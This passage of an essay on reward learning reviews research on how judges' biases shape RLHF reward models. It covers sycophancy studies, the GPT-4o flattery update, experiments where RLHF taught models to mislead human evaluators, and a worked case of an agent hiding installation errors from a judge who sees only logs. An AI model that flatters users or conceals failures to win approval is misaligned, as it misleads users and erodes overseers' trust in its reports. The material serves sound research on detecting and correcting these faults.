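A language model does have one advantage over the 2015 program, because it can use what Carla says. If she writes that she would hate to go home with nothing, the first reading becomes more plausible. If she writes that 60% is "basically one in three", the second reading does. To find out whether a model uses such remarks well, researchers would need to compare the wants it infers with independent evidence of what people want, since measuring how well it predicts choices would not be enough.

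### From naming a bias to correcting for it

Horter and colleagues come closest to testing correction directly. They used two sets of questions designed to trigger biases, and gave each question one sound answer and one biased answer. On the smaller set, which has 205 questions covering eight biases, GPT-5.2 Thinking identified the more biased answer 98.0% of the time. On the larger set, which covers 29 biases, a much smaller model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, did so 82.2% of the time. The researchers had first used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find and reverse the cases where Mistral consistently picked the wrong answer. Recent models therefore seem well able to identify textbook biases.

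The researchers then simulated judges who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. For each judgement, the language model estimated the probability $D$ that it reflected a bias, and the program set

$$\beta = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(\theta - D)}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the value of $D$ at which $\beta$ falls to a half, and $k$ controls how sharply it falls. Suppose, for example, that $\theta = 0.5$, $k = 10$, and $D$ is 0.9 for each of three biased judgements and 0.1 for a sound one. Then $\beta$ is 0.018 for each biased judgement and 0.982 for the sound one. If the reward model initially gives both answers equal scores, the sound judgement has about 18 times as much influence as the three biased ones combined.

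On the larger collection, the language model gave the sound answer 67.6% of the time after training on the corrected rewards and 1.8% of the time after training with $\beta$ fixed. Before either round of training, it gave the sound answer 42.4% of the time.

The 1.8% figure is strong evidence against the idea that a reward model will correct for bias without being trained to. The reward model that produced it started from Mistral-7B, and the instruction-following version of that network could usually identify the biased answer. This ability did not help because training rewarded the network for predicting the judges' preferences, including their mistakes. Knowledge of a bias can make such predictions more accurate, so it may make a reward model reproduce the bias more closely. The correction worked only after the researchers asked a language model about bias separately and changed the training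 to use its answer.

The correction also worked only for biases that the language model could recognise. For the 21 that Mistral identified more than 85% of the time, it raised the share of sound answers by over 80 percentage points. For the four that Mistral identified less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most one point.

This is progress on correction, but for an easier problem than the one Evans and his co-authors addressed. The questions had right answers, so the researchers knew what an unbiased judge would say. There is no such answer for whether Fred really wants to smoke. Lowering $\beta$ only reduces the influence of a suspect judgement. A quarter of the simulated judgements were sound, but if every judge had made the same mistake, the program would have had almost nothing to learn from. A model of hyperbolic discounting can learn from the mistake itself, as the possibly discounting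 model did when Alice left her task until the last day.

### Too late for the first turn

Implicit human models cannot be why researchers first turned to comparisons, because the reward networks of 2017 were not built on language models. Ziegler and colleagues built reward networks on language models two years later. Knowledge inside language models is not among the reasons Shah gave for changing direction, or among those in the abstract for Evans and Stuhlmüller's grant.

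Implicit human models can better explain why so few researchers returned to bias models after 2020. By then, someone who wanted a system to allow for temptation or overconfidence could ask a language model about them before trying to write a planner. Researchers may also have stayed away because they assumed language models already understood human error well enough. The 2024 tests did not support that assumption, at least for choices between gambles.

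## Whether comparisons remove human bias or move it into the judgement

Comparison data excludes the errors people make when they carry out a task, but a reward model can still learn the errors they make as judges, as Horter and colleagues showed in an experiment with simulated judges. Supporters of comparisons and supporters of bias models disagree first about how often real judges share a mistake and how easily developers can correct it.

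### Why a noise term cannot undo flattery

Suppose a user says something false and asks an assistant to comment. One answer warmly agrees and the other corrects the mistake. If judges prefer the flattering answer 70% of the time, the Bradley–Terry rule fits their choices with a reward gap of

$$\ln\frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx 0.85$$

in favour of flattery. Collecting more judgements only makes this estimate more precise.

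Allowing for 10% random answers makes the gap larger. Random answers would split evenly, so they account for 5 of the 70 points and 5 of the 30. That leaves 65 points against 25, a gap of $\ln(65/25) \approx 0.96$. Because this rule treats some of the votes for the correct answer as random, it gives attentive judges an even stronger estimated preference for flattery than the raw figures do. A noise term cannot correct a systematic error, because it cannot represent most people being wrong in the same direction.

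A structured bias model could represent this, for example by assuming that judges add a bonus to any answer that agrees with the user. But researchers can infer only the difference between this bonus and the true advantage of the correct answer from the judgements. The difference of 0.85 could mean that the correct answer is worth 1 more and the bonus is 1.85, or that the flattering answer is worth 0.85 more and the judges are right, with no bonus. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's problem again, but it is easier here because most of us would accept that a correct answer to a factual question is better than a false one. Researchers can then measure how often judges choose the false one.

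Training can turn a moderate preference for flattery into a strong habit. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses an idealised version of RLHF with the same kind of penalty that Ziegler and colleagues used to keep a model close to its starting point. In this version, training multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{r/\lambda}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

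With a reward gap of 0.85 and $\lambda = 1$, a model that agreed with false claims 20% of the time before training would agree 37% of the time afterwards. If the penalty were a third as strong, it would agree 76% of the time. A model that almost never agreed before training would change much less, so knowing the facts and being confident about them gives some protection.

### How often real judges reward agreement

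Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to seek approval in unwanted ways, such as endorsing a user's mistakes. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found it in all five assistants tested, which came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user suggested a wrong answer but added that they were really not sure, accuracy fell by up to 27%. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. The assistants also praised an argument more if the user claimed to have written it or to like it.

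To find out whether human judgements encouraged this, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset in which people had chosen the more helpful answer in each pair. GPT-4 described how the two answers differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and a statistical model used these descriptions to predict people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently one of the most predictive features. But the bias was much weaker than in the invented example. No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, and truthfulness also counted in an answer's favour.

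Sharma and colleagues then ran a harder test with 266 common misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 preferred a persuasive sycophantic answer to a bare correction 95% of the time. This figure overstates the problem, because the sycophantic answers were the best of 4,096 attempts and the corrections gave no explanation. When the correction did explain the mistake, the reward model usually preferred it, although it still chose the sycophantic answer 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. Crowd workers without internet access also preferred the truth less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. The workers had not stated the misconceptions themselves, so they probably chose wrongly because they did not know the facts, rather than because they enjoyed being agreed with.

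In a later study, *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated deserved from mistaken agreement by using a language model to grade how far each answer endorsed the user's claims and whether those claims were valid. The model's labels matched the majority of three human graders on 92% of 299 examples. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the more agreeable of two answers was preferred than the less agreeable one.

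| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The judges in HH-RLHF were crowd workers imagining they had written the requests. Chatbot Arena's judges were members of the public comparing answers to their own questions. Community Alignment's judges came from five countries, in a project designed to study differences in values. In all three datasets, the two answers were most often equally agreeable. If we split these ties evenly, the more agreeable answer in HH-RLHF won about 55% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of only 0.2. For invalid claims about morals or relationships in Chatbot Arena, it won about 62% of the time, a gap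 of nearly 0.5.

These results count against the idea that people always reward flattery, and suggest that how much they reward it depends a lot on who is judging. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the same person writes the question and judges the answers, because someone who holds a false belief will tend to prefer answers that confirm it. The Chatbot Arena figure fits this conjecture, but the datasets differ in too many other ways to test it.

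A small average preference can also hide large preferences on particular questions. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user expressed a false belief, generated 64 answers agreeing with the user and 64 correcting them for each question, and scored the answers with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. When the researchers had a language model write several answers and picked the one with the highest score, picking from more answers led to more agreement on these questions and less on the others. Optimising an assistant for a reward model's score therefore makes it more truthful on most questions but more sycophantic on a large minority.

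Some sycophancy comes from sources other than the judges. Sharma and colleagues found some in Claude 2 before reinforcement learning began, and training against the reward model then increased some forms of it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a description of the user just before the question increased inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points across 14 models. Even a perfect model of the judges would not remove this second effect, because it arises when someone uses the assistant.

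### Answers that are more convincing but no better

Judges can also favour answers that merely look good. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier findings that people approve flawed answers that are assertive or wordy. It also cites an experiment in which a model learned to write longer and worse answers because its reward came from upvotes on a question-and-answer website.

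Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers harder for people to detect. In the reading task, 35 people had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long story was correct, helped by a language model's argument for one of them. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests on it. Both groups earned more for correct decisions. The researchers compared each model before and after RLHF, using two different reward models for the reading task. The last two columns of the table cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

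| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from judgements of this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Accuracy barely improved in any of the three settings. The judges put no less effort into evaluating the models after RLHF, and those judging programs spent slightly longer on them. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less. Their programs were harder to read but more likely to pass the tests the students wrote. In one case, the program written after RLHF passed 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier one, but it passed every test the judge thought of.

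*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* raises a serious objection to these numbers. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models for the reading task never received the story. The language model received only the beginning, which was not enough to determine the answer in 86% to 88% of examples. Training under these conditions can make a model's answers more convincing but not more correct. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short.

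Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the reading task with the Chatbot Arena reward. They used a newer language model, gave it and the reward model the full story, and let the language model reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they withheld most of the story again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance. They did not rerun the other two settings or repeat the study with human judges.

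The human judges in the original study had the whole story, so the trained models had become better at misleading them. The critique casts doubt on whether ordinary RLHF would have this effect. The experiment is good evidence that training on a reward that cannot distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones produces persuasive errors, but weak evidence about training in which the reward model has the relevant information. Wen and colleagues' own results support this reading, since models they rewarded for being correct misled people far less often. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and point out that this incentive has already caused trouble in a deployed product.

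### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case outside the laboratory is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Around 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

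OpenAI had added a reward based on whether users gave an answer a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Its early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". A small group of users who tried the update before its release seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead because users had responded well.

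*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, repeats the company's explanation that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. This is close to the problem that Evans and his co-authors tried to model. Someone who presses the thumbs-up button straight after reading a flattering answer is in much the same position as Alice beside the donut store, because the pleasure comes before any harm. Asking people to judge an assistant's behaviour does not remove the effect of impatience if they judge it at the moment of temptation.

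The case is limited evidence because OpenAI published no measurements of how much each change contributed, and because users' thumbs-up ratings of their own conversations differ from a hired judge's comparisons. If OpenAI's account is right, the older reward signal had been limiting the bias that the new one encouraged, so the incident is better evidence of a danger in one source of feedback than of a fault in every reward model.

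### One score for judges who disagree

Judges also differ from one another, and the standard training loss does not record who gave which answer. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's judgements but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the judge's identity or the instructions they received. Hidden context can also include lapses in reasoning, so it covers some of the biases in the 2015 models.

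One example is an assistant that helps students apply to American universities. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for students on low incomes. Suppose that 80% of users prefer other content by 1 unit each, and the remaining 20% would each gain 20 units from hearing about the grant. On average, mentioning the grant is better by $0.2 \times 20 - 0.8 \times 1 = 3.2$ units. But the comparisons go 80 to 20 against mentioning it, so the reward model scores that answer lower by $\ln 4 \approx 1.4$. This happens because the comparisons record which answer each user prefers but not how much it matters to them.

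With more than two options, the majority's favourite can lose. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, given unlimited judgements of randomly chosen pairs, the Bradley–Terry rule ranks options by their Borda count, which is the average probability that an option beats another. Suppose 60% of judges rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Answer A beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its average is 0.6. Answer B loses to A 60% of the time but always beats C, so its average is $(0.4 + 1)/2 = 0.7$. The reward model gives B the highest score, although most judges prefer A. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) therefore treats reward modelling as a form of voting, with the known faults of this rule.

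B may be a reasonable compromise, since nobody ranks it last. But the judges in the majority could manipulate the result by pretending to like B least, which would lower its average to 0.4 and make A win. A single reward fitted to many people is therefore hard to interpret as what any of them wants, or even as a fair summary of what they all want.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that the reward model should predict a range of possible scores for each answer instead of one number. A wide range suggests that something outside the data affects the judgements. They tried this on data in which some judges had rated helpfulness and others had rated whether the assistant avoided harmful requests. The method detected the conflict without information about which criterion each judge had used. Treating answers with wide ranges cautiously also made the reward model much less likely to prefer answers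 that complied with "jailbreaks", which are prompts designed to get around an assistant's safety training.

This improvement doesn't require a theory of why people disagree, but it works only when they do. If nearly all judges are misled by the same flattering answer, the range will be narrow and the score will still be wrong.

### Correcting judges without a theory of them

Supporters of comparisons can reply that a formal model of a judge's errors is unnecessary if there are easier ways to prevent them. Clearer instructions are the obvious first step, and they helped Stiennon and colleagues' judges agree with the researchers more often. But agreement is a poor test for mistakes that people share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that judges who work under the same conditions may all lean the same way, and checking them against one another will not reveal this.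 The low figures for Community Alignment suggest that who judges and what they are asked can matter a great deal, although nobody has shown which made the difference.

There is little evidence for relying on experts. OpenAI's testers noticed a problem that ordinary users missed, but they did not identify it as sycophancy. The judges in Wen and colleagues' study were experienced readers and programmers, but the trained models still misled them. Giving judges more time may help, since the correct answers in the reading task came from groups of people with no time limit. That would be expensive for the tens of thousands of judgements a reward model needs.

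Leike and colleagues proposed giving judges help from AI, which could criticise an answer, debate it or write tests for a program. In 2024, Wen and colleagues considered such help promising but noted that most studies had not tested it on subtle, misleading errors, which matter most here.

Written principles have better support. Sharma and colleagues added a request for truthful answers before the text that Claude 2's reward model scored, and the model then favoured sycophantic answers less. The improvement was modest when they used the prompted model to pick the best of many answers about misconceptions, and a perfect judge would have done much better. OpenAI also says that new instructions to GPT-4o reduced much of the harm within hours, before it had finished restoring the old version.

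Principles can also introduce the error they are supposed to prevent. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a language model to turn values such as supportiveness and empathy into marking criteria, then trained a small model on the resulting scores. Criteria that emphasised these values produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than criteria that played them down. The effect is small, and the researchers had looked for values that would cause it, but it shows that replacing human judges with written rules does not guarantee unbiased judgement.

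The most precise fix is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues work out the smallest penalty that stops training from making a model more sycophantic. In the two-answer example, this penalty is 0.85, equal to the reward gap, and the model would still agree with false claims 20% of the time, as it did before training. They prove that this penalty changes the trained model as little as possible, but did not test it in training. They cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy when a reward model was used to choose among several answers.

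The penalty requires detecting agreement and knowing which beliefs are false. Agreement is hard to detect because an assistant can be polite without endorsing a claim, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes, or can endorse one by omission. A model in training may also learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

Subtracting a fixed amount for agreement arguably still relies on a model of the judge. It has the same effect as assuming that judges overvalue agreement by that amount, which is a structured bias model with one bias. Unlike in the 2015 approach, researchers choose the bias because they have seen it cause trouble, and set its size by looking at how the trained model behaves. This is much less work than describing a whole planner, but it can correct only for errors that somebody has already noticed.

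### Prospect theory in the training loss

One widely discussed method does build a psychological theory into training. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, start from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose between gambles. People in this theory judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, and losses weigh more heavily. If $z$ is the outcome and $z_0$ is the reference point, its perceived value is

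$$v(z) = \begin{cases} (z - z_0)^{0.88} & \text{if } z \geq z_0 \\ -2.25\,(z_0 - z)^{0.88} & \text{if } z < z_0 \end{cases}$$

where the numbers are typical values from experiments with money. Gaining \$100 is worth about 58 and losing \$100 about −130, so a typical person would refuse to bet \$100 on the toss of a coin.

KTO, short for Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, needs only a label for each answer saying whether it was desirable, such as a thumbs-up. The "outcome" $r$ is the logarithm of how much more probable the model in training makes the answer than the original model did. The reference point is an average of this quantity over the answers the model might give. As *SLIME* (2026) sets it out, the loss for each answer is

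$$\begin{cases} w_D\,\big[1 - \sigma(c(r - z_0))\big] & \text{if the answer is desirable} \\ w_U\,\sigma(c(r - z_0)) & \text{if it is undesirable} \end{cases}$$

Here $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$, and $c$ controls how quickly the perceived value levels off. Training makes desirable answers more likely and undesirable ones less likely, but has little further effect on an answer once its $r$ is far from the reference point.

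The method matched or outperformed direct preference optimization on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, even when the researchers split each comparison into one desirable answer and one undesirable one. It did as well after they removed up to 90% of the desirable answers. Companies have far more thumbs-up ratings than careful comparisons, so a method that can learn without comparisons has a practical advantage, whatever explains its performance.

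Ethayarajh and colleagues offer some evidence that the psychology helps. They define a class of "human-aware" losses, which value an answer relative to a reference point, and prove that direct preference optimization belongs to it. In their tests, two methods in this class did at least as well as two outside it, but the difference was statistically significant only for models with at least 13 billion parameters. The four methods also differ in many other ways, and the researchers accept that it is hard to say whether belonging to the class caused the difference.

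Other details make the psychological explanation less convincing. KTO replaces the curve that Kahneman and Tversky measured with a different one, because the original caused numerical problems in training. It leaves out their finding that people overestimate small chances. It also replaces the figure of 2.25 for losses with two adjustable weights, $w_D$ and $w_U$, which developers can use to compensate for having many more examples of one kind than the other. Ethayarajh and colleagues also found that a method with no learned reward, which gave +1 to every preferred answer and −1 to every rejected one, matched direct preference optimization on every model except the largest. The shape of a loss clearly matters, but a shape can work well in training without describing people accurately. A better test would be to compare the performance of weights measured from the actual judges with that of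 weights chosen by trial and error.

Even if the psychology explains the gains, KTO uses it for a different purpose than Evans and his co-authors did. They modelled impatience so that a program could infer what Alice wanted despite it. KTO is designed to maximise the value that people perceive, including their biases. If users give a thumbs-up to flattery, KTO treats flattery as desirable, and a heavier weight on each thumbs-down would apply equally to an honest answer that annoyed someone.

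## Whether more capable systems bring the old questions back

Supporters of comparisons and of bias models also disagree about what will happen as AI systems become more capable. The judges in the 2017 experiments watched clips of a second or two and could see nearly everything the robot did. A system that spends hours writing software, or helps one person for months, is much harder to judge. Supporters of bias models think researchers will again have to ask what people believed when they responded, and whether they would stand by their choices. Supporters of comparisons think a capable system can ask people what they want, explain what it has done, and learn from data how they behave.

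### Judges who see only the log

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when judges see only part of a system's work. People who rate ChatGPT's answers, for instance, may not have seen the web pages it read. The paper's main example is an AI agent that installs software by typing commands, while the judge sees only the resulting log. The agent can suppress error messages, so that a failed installation leaves no trace. If the log doesn't mention a program, the judge cannot tell whether the agent hid a failed installation or never tried to install it.

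To illustrate what training does in this case, suppose the installation succeeds half the time. A success is worth 10 to the user and always appears in the log. A failure with a visible error is worth −6. A hidden failure is worse, at −8, because the user has no error message to help repair the damage. Not trying is worth 0. A judge who sees an empty log thinks there is a 25% chance of a hidden failure and a 75% chance that the installation was not tried, so the judge values the log at $0.25 \times (-8) + 0.75 \times 0 = -2$.

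| What the agent does | True average value | Average value to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Tries, and shows any error | 2 | 2 |
| Tries, and hides any error | 1 | 4 |
| Does not try | 0 | −2 |

Ordinary RLHF learns the values in the last column, so it trains the agent to hide its errors. The judge knows about the trick and dislikes it, but is not suspicious enough. Hiding errors would stop earning more reward only if the judge thought that more than 75% of empty logs hide a failure. The judge's estimate is 25%, but after training all of them do. A judge who knew exactly how the agent behaved and reasoned perfectly would value its behavior correctly on average, but Lang and colleagues consider that case unrealistic.

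Lang and colleagues call this fault deceptive inflation. The agent leads the judge to overestimate its results by more than the best policy would, and so it scores better. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive. A judge who is too suspicious causes the opposite fault, overjustification, in which the agent gives up real value to avoid being underrated. For example, if an installer prints nothing when it succeeds, the agent may produce a long log that the user doesn't want, to prove it did the work. They compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting going over last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next. They proved that if the same events always produce the same log, an agent that RLHF has steered away from the best behaviour must have at least one of these faults.

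A program that knew what the judge believed could do better. It would treat the judge's −2 as an average over two possibilities, with $F$ for the value of a hidden failure and $S$ for the value of not trying:

$$0.25F + 0.75S = -2$$

If the program is also given $S = 0$, it can work out that $F = -8$ and train the agent to show its errors. But $F = 4$ and $S = -4$ fit the judge's answers equally well, and with those values the agent should hide every failure. So even a perfect model of the judge's beliefs may not be enough to determine what the judge wants. In Lang and colleagues' version, this ambiguity arises because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages.

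They tested the correction with a simulated judge in four versions of two small installation tasks. Ordinary RLHF missed the best policy in all four, while the corrected method, which was given the judge's beliefs, found it in three. In one of those three, the theory had predicted that some ambiguity would remain, and the researchers attributed that success to luck. They also proved that if there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the model of the judge's beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred rewards.

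Evans and his co-authors faced the same problem in their example of Beth, who walks past a noodle shop that is closed. Her route is evidence that she likes noodles only if she thought the shop was open, just as approval of an empty log is evidence about hidden failures only if the judge suspects one. The judge's beliefs play the same role as $p(s)$, the initial beliefs in the 2015 model. The earlier work inferred beliefs and preferences together, which was in one way more ambitious than Lang and colleagues' approach, which assumes that the beliefs are known. But Beth's mistake about the shop was an accident, whereas RLHF rewards an agent for causing the judge to make mistakes that make its work look better.

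Lang and colleagues keep the softmax rule for the judge's choices, although they cite the 2015 paper as part of the evidence that the rule is false. They call the rule an optimistic assumption because they expect the problems to be at least as bad with real judges.

### What the judge thought they were approving

The obvious difficulty is finding out what a judge believes. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) starts from an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Judges watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only between the camera and the ball. If we knew that they thought the hand had grasped the ball, we could treat their approval as evidence that grasping is good, and stop rewarding the hand for blocking the view.

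Nobody watching a complicated task assigns a probability to every possible sequence of events, as the earlier theory required. Lang and Forré therefore assume that people think in terms of features, such as whether a program is valid or has a security flaw. If $R_f$ is how much the person likes feature $f$, the true value of a piece of work and the value the judge gives it are

$$G = \sum_f \lambda_f R_f \qquad\text{and}\qquad G_{\text{judge}} = \sum_f \epsilon_f R_f$$

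where $\lambda_f$ is how much of the feature is present and $\epsilon_f$ is how much of it the judge believes is present. The judge's wants are the same in both sums, so a mistaken judgement can still reveal them.

In one of their examples, a judge scores code without noticing its security flaw. Suppose the judge gives the program 2 points for being valid (the scores here are invented). If this is the only flawed program the judge sees, the feedback doesn't show how much they dislike security flaws, and a reward function that favours insecure code would fit it perfectly. Now suppose the judge sees another valid program, notices its flaw and scores it −3. The flaw must be worth −5 to them, so the first program should also have scored −3. This correction doesn't require the judge to find the flaw they missed, as long as the model of their beliefs includes the fact that they missed it.

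This works in general if every combination of features that could occur can be built from combinations that judges believe they have seen. In particular, judges must sometimes notice each kind of flaw. If a system can fail in a way that no judge recognises, the judges' feedback cannot show how bad that failure would be.

To apply the idea, Lang and Forré propose replacing the hand-written list of features with a foundation model, a large network trained on very broad data. The network would read the full record of what the system did, and an altered copy would represent what the judge thinks happened. Developers would train a simple scorer on the copy's internal features until its scores matched the judge's feedback, then attach the same scorer to the original network.

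It is less clear how to make the copy share the judge's mistakes. If the judge is only missing information, developers could show the copy the same incomplete evidence. If the judge fails to understand the evidence, developers could prompt the copy to think like a typical human evaluator, or use a version of the network from earlier in training, which might have similar blind spots. Lang and Forré call this the most speculative part of their proposal, and they report no experiments. The copy may imitate a mistaken judge in what it writes while still representing internally the flaw that the judge missed.

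If the proposal worked, reward learning would again include a model of an ignorant human, but nobody would have to write it. The model would be implicit in the network, though developers would have to use it explicitly, as Horter and colleagues did when they corrected for bias.

### Long visits and wasted evenings

People can also have all the relevant information and still choose something they will regret. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes a party guest who has eaten nearly all the potato chips in a bowl. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest is hoping someone will move it out of reach. If the bowl held salad, refilling it automatically would be fine.

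Their model of an online platform divides each user into an impulsive self and a considered self. After each post or video, there is a probability $p$ that the impulsive self goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise the considered self decides whether to leave. It gets an average value $v$ from each item for as long as it remains interested, which it does with probability $q$ after each item. Every item also costs it $W$, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. The average number of items in a visit, $T$, and the net benefit to the considered self, $S$, are

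$$T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p} \qquad\qquad S = \frac{v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

In each formula, the first term covers the part of the visit the user wants, and the second covers the items they then consume only on impulse. If $S$ would be negative, the user stays away. The table uses invented values, with $v = 2$ and $W = 1$.

| Content | $q$ | $p$ | Items per visit | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
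| Original | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Holds the considered self's interest for longer | 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Tempts the impulsive self | 0.9 | 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| Tempts it slightly more | 0.9 | 10/11 | 20 | 0 |

A platform that measures only the length of visits can't distinguish the second row from the last. Visits are twice as long in both, but the user's benefit has doubled in the second row and disappeared in the last. If $p$ rises any further, the user quits and visits fall from 20 items to none. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that when only $p$ can change, the longest visits always occur where the user gains nothing.

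Tempting content may also be more valuable. If the value of each item rose steadily from 2 to 2.4 as $p$ went from 0 to 1, the user's benefit would be highest, at 11, when $p$ was 0.5. Visits would keep getting longer until $p$ was about 0.93, where the benefit would again be zero. A platform therefore can't solve the problem just by removing whatever people find hard to resist.

The platform's only goal in this model is to make its users happy, so its failure comes from wrong assumptions about what they want rather than from the pursuit of profit. Kleinberg and colleagues add that a browser plug-in working purely for the user would make the same mistake if it learned only from engagement. An AI assistant that treated long or frequent conversations as proof that it was helping would presumably make it too.

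The considered self is a Sophisticated agent, like Beth. It takes its own lapses into account when deciding whether to visit, so someone may avoid a website for weeks and then spend an entire evening on it. The model also treats the considered self's preferences as the user's real ones. Most people who regret such evenings would agree, but this is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, and data about visits could not confirm it.

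### An assistant that remembers

An assistant that serves one person for months can have evidence that a platform lacks. Suppose Fred asks it at noon to help him stop smoking, and at midnight asks where he can still buy cigarettes. An assistant that handled each request separately would help with both, but one that remembered the first could detect the conflict. Over several months, it could also check whether Fred's wishes reverse whenever a cigarette is within reach, as hyperbolic discounting predicts.

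That would be better evidence than the 2015 program had, because it would include Fred's plans as well as his actions. The assistant would still need a reason to give more weight to what he says at noon. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people's preferences come in layers, which differ in time horizon and abstraction, and that it is unclear which layer should take priority. Always favouring the longest-term plan would not be safe either, because someone who has resolved to work every weekend may be right to give in when a friend invites them out.

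The wishes an assistant remembers can also go out of date. If it learns in January that its user wants promotion above everything else, it may still arrange her life around that goal after she has a child in June, even if her priorities have changed. *Constructive Alignment* warns that a system fitted to a snapshot of someone's preferences may misrepresent their longer-term commitments. It also argues that people form preferences partly through interacting with AI systems. The 2015 model treated Alice's liking for each restaurant as fixed, which is reasonable for a single walk. But an assistant that recommended restaurants to her every day would help create the tastes it was trying to infer.

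### Helping to build a house without seeing the plan

An assistant that works beside someone has to infer their goal while there is still time to help. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a version of the block-building video game Minecraft. A person and an assistant build a house together, but only the person has the plan. Together they earn a point for each block that either of them correctly places or removes, and lose a point for each mistake. There were more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier experiments of this kind.

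This is an assistance game, the kind of game Shah thought captured much of what it means to be helpful. The assistant's reward depends on the house, so the assistant gains nothing by making a judge think the work is better than it is. But training an assistant this way requires a model of how the person will act, which RLHF does not.

A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to build almost nothing, because its early guesses about the house were usually wrong and lost points. The new algorithm separates guessing from acting. One network predicts what the finished house will look like and what the person will do next. A search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go at a superhuman level, then uses these predictions to choose moves. With a simulated builder, the assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the number of blocks the builder had to place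 or break from 200 to 158.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of the human builder. For human data, they recorded five people in 18 building sessions. The table shows four of the models. The second column shows each model's error in predicting the actions of people building alone, so lower is better.

| Builder | Prediction error | House finished after 5 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
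| Trained for reward, roughly following the softmax rule | 12.23 | 96% | 100% |
| Trained for reward with AlphaZero | 6.85 | 97% | 100% |
| Imitates the recorded people | 1.89 | 17% | 71% |
| Imitates them and plans ahead | 1.98 | 44% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 95% |

The two models trained only for reward built far too quickly and predicted people badly. Imitation predicted individual actions best, but its small errors accumulated, so it built more slowly than people do. Adding planning to imitation brought the pace close to people's, and these combined models generally produced the best assistants.

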